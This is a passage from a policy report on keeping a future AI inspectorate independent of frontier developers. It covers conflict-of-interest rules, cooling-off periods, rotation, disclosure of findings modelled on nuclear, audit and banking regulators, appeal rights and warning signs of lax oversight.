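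The study's evidence on status is the most relevant to inspectors. Experts described company executives who dismissed outside critics as out of date and claimed that only people who build AI models understand them. An inspector without an engineering background could easily start to believe this. Many interviewees also thought that no one could do much about cultural capture, the tendency to adopt the industry's view.

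The interviews covered how policy is written rather than inspection. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer. The researchers counted how many experts mentioned a channel, which does not show how much it affected decisions. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion, calling the companies' control over regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

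Keeping inspectors independent is harder in AI than in most industries. Very few companies train frontier models, so a specialist who leaves an inspectorate has few obvious employers, and she will have inspected at least one of them. Many candidates will also hold shares in a developer from a previous job. An inspector with $3 million in a developer's shares would lose $300,000 if a critical finding cut their value by 10%, which could be most of her annual salary.

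Many people in AI also know each other. One of the experts told Wei and colleagues about asking a group of fierce critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind. A large share had. Former employees of the big developers also work at AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office. In Lake Charles, people had grown up together, hunted together and worked on the same platforms. AI researchers are more likely to have worked in the same laboratory, but an inspector may find it just as awkward to report a friend.

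### The conflict rules now in force

Staff at AISI, CAISI and the AI Office must follow the general rules for British, American and EU public servants, respectively. Each organisation may also have unpublished internal rules.

| Body | Shares in a developer | Former employer | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Staff must declare relevant holdings, and managers can order a sale | Managers decide case by case | Some staff need permission for up to two years after leaving |
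| CAISI | Holders generally may not work on matters that affect the company | Staff normally avoid matters involving it for one year | Staff must drop work that affects a company while discussing a job there, but can then join at once; they may never represent it to the government on a specific case they handled |
| EU AI Office | Staff may not hold an interest large enough to impair their independence | The Commission checks for conflicts before hiring | Staff must report new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid one linked to their last three years' work |

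The American rules leave the largest gap. An evaluator who starts discussing a job with a developer must stop work that affects it, unless she gets a waiver, but she doesn't have to wait before joining. She could finish testing the developer's model one week, open job talks the next and join soon afterwards, provided she never contacted the government about that test on the company's behalf. Unless confidentiality rules stopped her, she could tell her new colleagues how CAISI designs its tests. KPMG wanted similar information from Sweet. EU officials have discretion to block such a move, but they may hesitate to use it against people who came on short contracts.

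General ethics officers may also miss conflicts of interest specific to AI. One expert told Wei and colleagues that these officers often know too little about the industry and its jobs to review conflicts properly. An officer might spot shares in OpenAI but overlook free computing credits or a consulting contract with a company that sells services based on a developer's models.

### Remedies and their costs

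#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period stops an inspector from joining a firm for some time after she leaves the inspectorate. Since 2005, senior American bank examiners have had to wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. The ban weakens the incentive to please a future employer and gives secrets time to go out of date.

If an AI inspector were barred only from later working for the company she inspected, its rivals would still pay for what she knows. But a ban covering all frontier developers would close off most of the best-paid jobs in her field. Von Knebel warns that restrictions of this kind can deter talented applicants, and an inspectorate that already pays less than the companies would have few to spare.

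The inspectorate could reduce that cost by paying people while they wait. If its 67 model evaluators, training engineers and security specialists earned $400,000 each and stayed six years on average, about 11 would leave each year. Paying everyone who left a year's salary would cost about $4.5 million, an eighth of the estimated $36 million salary bill. The cost would be lower in practice because many would leave for universities or other public bodies. Those being paid could spend the year teaching or doing research that didn't involve a developer.

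A paid waiting period of one year seems long enough. Inspection plans and knowledge of unreleased models lose much of their value within a year, as the KPMG partner's remark to Sweet suggests. A second year would double the cost, deter more applicants and protect little more information. Staff who never handled a developer's secrets should not have to wait.

#### Reporting job talks and reviewing past work

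Simpler rules would deal with the conduct at Lake Charles. An inspector should tell her manager as soon as she discusses a job with a developer, and stop working on that developer the same day. If she takes the job, colleagues should regrade her findings from the previous 12 months. American law already requires credit-rating agencies to do a similar review when an analyst joins a company whose debt she helped to rate. Regrading would take a few days for each departure and would also protect honest inspectors from suspicion.

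An inspector recruited from a frontier AI developer should not inspect that company for two years. Someone hired from OpenAI, for example, could still help colleagues understand how the company organises its records.

#### Rotation

American bank regulators generally move the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. Rotation breaks up friendships and brings in someone who may question what her predecessor accepted, but it also loses knowledge of the firm. If an inspector needs six months to learn how a developer works, she spends 10% of her time learning if she moves every five years and 17% if she moves every three.

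Five years with one developer is the better choice for most of the 18-member team, with three or four members moving each year so that those who remain remember what the company promised. Team leaders could move after three years, since they have the most influence over how serious a finding looks. Rotation has limits when there are only five developers, because inspectors will keep meeting the same people at conferences wherever they are assigned.

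#### Bans on shares

Inspectors should be banned from owning shares in any frontier developer, or in a company with a large stake in one. The ban would remove an obvious conflict of interest and place almost no burden on the inspectorate. It should also cover inspectors' spouses and dependent children, but allow broad index funds, because a single company usually makes little difference to their value.

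A recruit may own shares in a private AI developer and be unable to sell them yet. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, would not help, because she would know it held those shares. The law could give her 12 months to sell and bar her from work on that developer until she has done so. A large tax bill on the sale might also put her off joining. American ethics law lets some officials postpone the tax on a required sale if they reinvest the money in approved funds, and other countries could copy this.

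#### Two-person teams

Inspectors who work in pairs can watch each other, and a company would have to win over both. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, an Interior Department safety board recommended that the offshore regulator consider sending inspectors out in pairs. Pairing everyone all the time would be wasteful, but pairing inspectors just for interviews and for examining individual training runs would add about 140 days of work to a team's year, or 4% of its time.

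The two inspectors who flew to the football game in Atlanta worked in the same office and had the same friend in the industry. To avoid such shared ties, an AI inspectorate should pair an engineer who used to work at a developer with an investigator who never has.

#### Overlapping agencies

*Inconsistent Regulators* gives the best evidence for letting a second agency examine the same firm, since federal bank examiners often lowered ratings that their state colleagues would have left unchanged. The second agency must also have the power to act. At Washington Mutual, the deposit insurer saw the danger, but the bank's main supervisor resisted a harsher rating.

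A complete second inspectorate for five developers would need another 130 people. Foreign inspectorates could provide part of the benefit with fewer extra staff, for example if British and EU officials led the horizontal examination in alternate years and shared the results. Companies would complain about duplicate questions, with some justification, so the agencies should agree on a common format for records. The arrangement would also help counter favouritism towards domestic firms, which hiring bans and rules on share ownership do not address.

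#### Peer review

Peer review is even cheaper. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of foreign regulators to examine a country's nuclear regulator, usually for about two weeks. But visitors can be too polite or too trusting. A team that went to Japan in 2007 considered the nuclear regulator effectively independent of the government's energy agency, although both belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Five years later, the parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident reached almost the opposite conclusion.

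Reviewers of an AI inspectorate should study its decisions as well as its rules. They could take 20 closed findings, remove the names of the companies and inspectors, and grade the evidence again. If the inspectorate had consistently given one developer milder grades than the reviewers did, its director would have to explain why.

#### Careers that don't lead to a developer

All these rules work better if fewer inspectors want to join the companies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules, and scholarships in return for public service, which would make evaluation a profession in its own right. They compare this with how intelligence agencies recruit specialists who could earn more elsewhere. An inspector with a permanent contract, a respected qualification and a realistic chance of promotion has less to gain from pleasing a developer.

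## Publishing findings and holding the inspectorate to account

Outsiders can judge an inspectorate mainly by what it publishes. But a company may tell inspectors less if its admissions will become public, and published details of a dangerous model could help an attacker. American regulators of nuclear power, corporate auditing and banking have dealt with this conflict in very different ways.

### Three disclosure regimes

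#### Nuclear power

The NRC publishes inspection reports for each plant, and its website shows the colour of each plant's most significant findings over the past year. It makes an exception for security findings. In 2004 the commission decided to withhold their details so that attackers could not read about weak points in a plant's defences. EHS Today's *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* explains that the commission later began to publish covering letters that state whether inspectors found a problem.

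The public can learn a good deal about security inspections even when the details are secret. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 162 security inspections in 2025 and 64 findings, sorted by severity. It also reports that defences were ineffective in 2 of 33 exercises that simulated an armed attack. The NRC puts the details of each finding in a separate document that it withholds from the public, and the law requires a classified version for Congress.

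The NRC probably loses little candour by publishing its findings, because its resident inspectors can see the plant and read its fault reports whether or not managers are forthcoming. But publication gives operators a reason to dispute a finding's colour-coded safety rating.

Public totals also let outsiders question the regulator. The NRC's security findings fell by 48% in 2025. The NRC attributes this partly to better results in areas such as cybersecurity and partly to a change in how it inspects. It adds that a government shutdown interrupted its work. But inspections fell by only 10%, so findings per inspection fell by about 42%. These totals give a member of Congress grounds to ask whether plants improved or inspectors became more lenient, which the totals alone cannot show.

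#### Company audit

The PCAOB must publish a report on every inspection of a firm that audits public companies. The first part of each report describes audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. It does not name the audited companies, a choice the board made in its early days, according to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*.

The second part criticises the firm's system of quality control, and the public usually never sees it. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the board publishes these criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix problems and makes it less risky to discuss them. But outsiders cannot tell whether the board accepted a weak fix. Publication can also come long after the 12 months. In October 2011 the board released criticisms of Deloitte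 from a report dated May 2008.

The published part recently raised doubts about the PCAOB itself. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, examined the latest results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026). Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the figure fell from 28% to 5% in a year, and Kramer puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 6,000.

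Kramer suspects that the regulator became more lenient. The SEC had replaced most of the board and cut its budget. Firms can privately challenge draft findings before the board and then the SEC, and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, possibly because some firms had done so. He concedes that this is speculation. The firms had been improving for two years, and a change in which audits the inspectors selected could also have lowered the rate. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, favours inspecting a firm's whole system of quality control. That approach may find deeper faults, but it could also move criticism from the published part of the report to the secret part.

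#### Banking

Bank examinations are almost entirely confidential. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) restrict disclosure of examination reports, supervisors' assessments and letters, and even passages in a bank's own documents that would reveal what supervisors said. The main exception is for final enforcement orders. Regulators accept some duties in return for the banks' openness. In July 2026 they promised to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering that someone may have stolen its confidential information (Federal Reserve, 2026).

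Keeping supervisory findings secret encourages banks to be frank and reduces the risk that a critical report will set off a run, but it also hides slow supervision. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank did not know about its 31 open findings, so outsiders could not ask why supervisors had left them open.

Congress made one part of this system public in 1989, when it required bank regulators to publish their enforcement orders. Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that regulators then issued more orders and intervened sooner. The change was larger in counties with more newspapers, which suggests that regulators cared about their reputations. But the orders also became longer and relied more on standard phrases. According to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, banks that received an order were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than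 under the old system, because depositors withdrew their money. The same law changed much else about banking, so publication may not explain all of these changes.

The main argument for secrecy in banking applies only weakly to AI, because a frontier developer has no depositors who can ruin it in a day by withdrawing their money. The NRC's reason for withholding security details applies much better.

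### Whether publicity changes conduct

The best evidence that publicity deters violations comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local media about employers facing fines, generally only those of $40,000 or more. A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so which employers near the cutoff got a press release was almost random. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this to compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces near employers just above and just below the cutoff.

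After a press release, compliance at other facilities improved by 73%, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, and injuries fell. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. The effect reached employers up to 50 km away. Johnson (2022) reported in a later presentation that it was larger where local newspapers were strong and much larger where more workers belonged to unions. He concludes that employers improved because they feared how their workers would respond.

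One notice about a frontier developer is unlikely to replace 210 inspections. OSHA's releases reached thousands of small employers that might not have known they could face such fines, whereas the few large AI developers already follow news about one another closely. The effect on workers may carry over better to AI, because AI engineers are scarce and many care about safety. A developer could lose staff after a public finding that it had skipped a test.

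Published grades can also distort inspections. Health inspectors in Los Angeles County give each restaurant a score out of 100, but the public sees only a letter, and an A requires at least 90. For some violations, the inspector can deduct two points or four, depending on severity. In 2017 the county added a three-point penalty for restaurants with more than one four-point violation. A restaurant with two of them and no other faults would now score 89 and lose its A. If the inspector marked one of the violations as less severe, the restaurant would score 94 and keep its A.

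Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, compared similar inspections in which the new rule did and did not put the letter grade at risk. When the grade was at risk, inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction. Those who responded most to the letter grade seemed stricter overall than their colleagues, so removing the most lenient inspectors would not be enough to solve the problem.

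Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections and found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A grade. In New York, a good score poorly predicted how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection, and disputes over grades took inspectors away from more serious hazards. An AI inspectorate should therefore publish what a company did instead of giving it a single overall grade.

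### A disclosure rule for AI findings

Nguyen and colleagues' proposal for three levels of disclosure, described earlier, separates information by audience. An inspectorate also needs to decide when to publish. One possible rule, using the earlier scale of urgent, serious and ordinary findings, is:

| When | What the inspectorate publishes | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Five working days after the company receives an urgent or serious finding | The company's name, the duty it broke, the dates of the breach and its discovery, the severity and the repair deadline | Evidence and technical details |
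| When the company completes the repair or misses the deadline | The evidence, the inspectors' reasons, the company's reply and the result of any test of the repair | Details that would help an attacker or identify a witness |
| After a yearly review, if the danger has passed | Remaining technical details | Attack methods, flaws that nobody has fixed, secret test questions and unreleased model designs |

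Until the review releases them, only officials with security clearance and a need to know would see the technical details in the last row.

Ordinary findings would become public at the second stage. All findings would therefore be published eventually, which would weaken the incentive to grade a serious fault as ordinary. Some incentive would remain because an early notice is more embarrassing, so the yearly regrading suggested earlier would still be useful.

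This rule is stricter than that of the PCAOB, which keeps a quality-control criticism secret if the firm fixes the fault. Developers would no longer be rewarded with secrecy for a quick repair, although the published report would show that they had met the deadline. In exchange, the public could see whether the inspectorate accepts poor repairs. That exchange seems worthwhile because an AI inspectorate could use daily fines to encourage speed.

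The rule should also protect candour. If a company reported the breach itself, the notice should say so and the inspectorate should reduce any fine. The inspectorate should never publish the names of staff who helped inspectors, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over their contact with outsiders.

Secrecy also tends to spread. Nguyen and colleagues warn that officials apply national-security labels more widely when the law doesn't define them. Critics have accused NRC staff of withholding fire-safety documents that operators had not asked to keep secret. The law should therefore list what the inspectorate may withhold, require written reasons for each decision, and make the inspectorate publish the number of findings it has withheld. A statutory deadline for each stage would also make it harder for a government to halt publication, as happened to CAISI in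 2026.

#### An invented finding

Suppose that under a developer's safety framework, staff may not use a new model until the company has tested the model's hacking skills. Inspectors learn from the logs that staff have used one for seven weeks and that the company never ran the test. The inspectors run the test themselves, and the model finds 12 previously unknown flaws in software that hospitals use to store patient records.

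The inspectorate should treat these as two findings. The skipped test is a serious breach by the company, and the public can safely learn about it. Five working days after sending the finding, the inspectorate publishes a notice that the developer gave staff a model without running the required test and has 30 days to put things right. The notice also shows outsiders that the inspectorate missed the breach for seven weeks.

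Inspectors at first keep the model's ability to find flaws secret, because announcing it then would tell thieves which company to attack. They have the company restrict access to the model within 24 hours and check that nobody can steal its weights.

The makers of the hospital software need to know about the flaws at once, but they are neither the public nor officials with security clearance. The rule therefore needs an exception for anyone who can fix a problem or must protect themselves from it. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the inspectorate could do the same. It would tell each maker only about the flaws in its own product. If the developer had already released the model, hospitals would need a general warning immediately.

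After 30 days, inspectors check the repair. The company has to run the missing test and show that staff can no longer open an untested model. The inspectorate then publishes its evidence and the company's reply, whether or not the company has passed. Once the software makers have fixed the flaws, the inspectorate can add that the model found 12 of them. It withholds the method for as long as publishing it would help someone find similar flaws.

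The developer will complain, with some justification, that the first notice harms its reputation before it can appeal. It should therefore have those five working days to correct factual errors, and the inspectorate should print its reply next to the notice. If an appeal succeeds, the inspectorate should publish the correction in the same place and as prominently. But the developer should not be able to delay the notice by disputing its severity.

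### Who inspects the inspectors

#### Legislatures and auditors

A legislature can cut an inspectorate's budget, change its law and question its director in public. But it often pays attention only after a disaster, and secrecy rules can limit what it learns. Kramer thinks Congress could probably obtain the PCAOB's confidential records for a public hearing, but no court has decided the point. An AI law should avoid this doubt by giving a named committee access to all findings, with the most sensitive ones open only to members and staff with clearance.

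Auditors-general and inspectors-general have more time for detail. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) judged the programme fundamentally sound but found unclear guidance, repetitive tasks and inaccurate records of staff time. It counted 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, eight of whom had less than a year's experience. The NRC plans to reduce its cybersecurity inspections from 27 a year to 19.

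That audit defined a robust programme as one with qualified inspectors, good procedures and enough resources. A programme could meet all three conditions and still miss serious faults, so the auditor of an AI inspectorate should also repeat a few completed inspections each year with different specialists and compare the results.

An auditor needs protection from the government too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors-general without the notice to Congress that the law required. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General is better protected, since removing him takes a vote of both houses of Parliament.

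Some reviews of the inspectorate should start automatically. When an American bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector-general must investigate what supervisors did. An AI law could require a similar investigation after any incident that causes serious harm, or any serious breach that the inspectorate first learns about from the press. Some of the reviewers could come from foreign inspectorates and use the blind regrading of closed findings suggested in the previous section.

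#### Courts and public-interest groups

Courts mostly check whether an inspectorate has been too harsh, because a fined company has a strong reason to sue. People endangered by a lenient decision may not know about it or may have no right to sue. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed to correct this imbalance by giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the same right to go to court.

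The EU has a partial version of this in its AI Act Advisory Forum, which can only advise. On 16 November 2026 the forum elected two co-chairs, one for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, according to Uuk. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, an advocacy group. The AI Office briefed the forum on enforcement.

Groups with a formal role could become too close to the companies or use their position to raise money. They also need specialists, who are hard to find outside the industry and government. Three people who wrote or advised on Ziosi's report on California's law have since joined the state's emergency office, Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. A government could pay a group's costs for a fixed term and let several groups compete for the role. One cleared representative could examine the withheld findings,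 and the group could ask a court to order the inspectorate to act if it missed a legal deadline. Letting the group attend every discussion with a developer, as Ayres and Braithwaite suggest, would probably discourage frank talk.

### When inspectors are slow, costly or arbitrary

Every institution described so far pushes an inspectorate to be stricter or more careful, but an inspectorate may also be too cautious. An inspector who wrongly approves a model may face a public inquiry, while nobody investigates her if she delays a useful model for six months.

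*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) makes this complaint about British nuclear regulation. John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led a taskforce that the prime minister had asked for radical reforms. It concluded that the system "punishes failure but cannot reward success", and that officials rely on complex procedures because following them excuses a poor result. Up to six regulators can be involved in one defence project, with nobody in charge. The taskforce also blamed slow government departments, and companies that face little competition and so have little reason to reduce costs or question an expensive demand.

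The taskforce made 47 recommendations. The government, not each regulator, would decide how much risk is tolerable. One regulator would lead on each project, and a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation would make the final decision on major disputes, hearing the arguments in public unless national security prevented it.

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It also said it would immediately appoint a lead regulator for nuclear projects, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The government aims to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. The Nuclear Industry Association welcomed the review, and Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025) reported that the prime minister had pledged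 to extend its approach to other infrastructure. Conservation groups objected to a proposal that would let developers pay into a nature fund instead of studying and reducing the damage at each site.

Support from the nuclear industry does not show that regulation caused most of the delays, and the review says that other factors matter. It takes the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. It also does not cite the consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies, so readers cannot easily check its examples of excessive caution. But it praises the industry's safety record and says it does not intend to weaken safety. Its complaint about too many regulators seems the most useful for AI, where one developer may soon answer to the EU and three American states, and Britain and Australia are planning their own regulators.

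American inspectors create unnecessary work too. Before a one-week cybersecurity visit to a nuclear plant, the NRC sends the operator three rounds of questions, starting 120 days ahead. The NRC's inspector-general found some of this work redundant. Operators also pay for inspectors' time by the hour, so errors in time records can affect their bills. An AI inspectorate should publish how long its decisions take and what they cost, and stop asking for any record that inspectors have not used in two years.

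#### Appeal rights

A developer should have a fair and quick way to challenge a decision. The law could give it the right to:

- see the evidence, or have a lawyer with security clearance see the parts that must stay secret;
- ask for a review within 15 working days by senior staff who did not work on the case;
- appeal to an independent tribunal of a judge and two technical experts, which must decide within 60 days;
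- get a hearing within three working days if the inspectorate has ordered a pause or shutdown;
- point to published decisions in which the inspectorate treated another company more leniently for the same fault.

The tribunal should decide for itself what happened, what the law means and whether a fine is too high. On technical judgements, such as whether a company's tests were hard enough, it should overrule the inspectors only if their judgement had no reasonable basis. Otherwise a developer that can afford more experts would often win by producing more reports. An order to prevent imminent harm should stay in force unless the tribunal suspends it.

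Appeals can also hide leniency, as Kramer suspects they did at the PCAOB. An AI inspectorate should publish how many draft findings it withdrew or downgraded after a company objected, who made each decision, and whether that person had ever worked for the company.

### Signs that an inspectorate is failing

An outsider can look for the following signs if the inspectorate publishes enough:

| Sign | What to count | Possible innocent explanation |
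|---|---|---|
| No adverse findings, or a sudden fall | Findings per inspection, by company | The companies improved, or inspectors changed what they examine |
| Repeated findings without escalation | Findings that return within two years, and what the inspectorate did each time | A technical problem has no good solution yet |
| Vacancies | Unfilled specialist posts, and the share of staff still in training | The inspectorate is growing quickly |
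| Incidents first revealed by others | Serious incidents that inspectors learned about from the press, victims or foreign regulators | The company hid the incident well |
| Late publication | Days between the inspection and the report | An appeal or a danger to security caused the delay |
| Growing secrecy | Share of findings withheld, and for how long | More models have dangerous abilities |

Kramer's suspicions about the PCAOB rest on several signs, since one alone would prove little. Besides the sharp fall in deficiencies, he noticed that the PCAOB had published a study of the firms' improvement the year before, but nothing similar about the much larger improvement in 2025. An inspectorate that believes the companies it inspects have become safer should be able to explain what those companies changed.

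Repeated findings are easier to interpret. Thomson Reuters reported that the PCAOB had criticised Deloitte and Grant Thornton over quality control for a fourth year in a row. The firms may have had new faults each year, or found the old ones hard to repair. But if a frontier developer kept breaking the same rule, outsiders should expect larger fines or a restriction on its work by the second or third breach.

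The number of incidents that others reveal first is probably the best single test of the inspectorate, because it cannot improve that number by grading more gently. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press, which is a warning of this kind, although the Commission's enforcement powers were only three months old. A new inspectorate will miss incidents in its first year, but if journalists and victims are still finding most of the serious ones first in its third year, the legislature should find out whether it lacks staff, access or the will to look.
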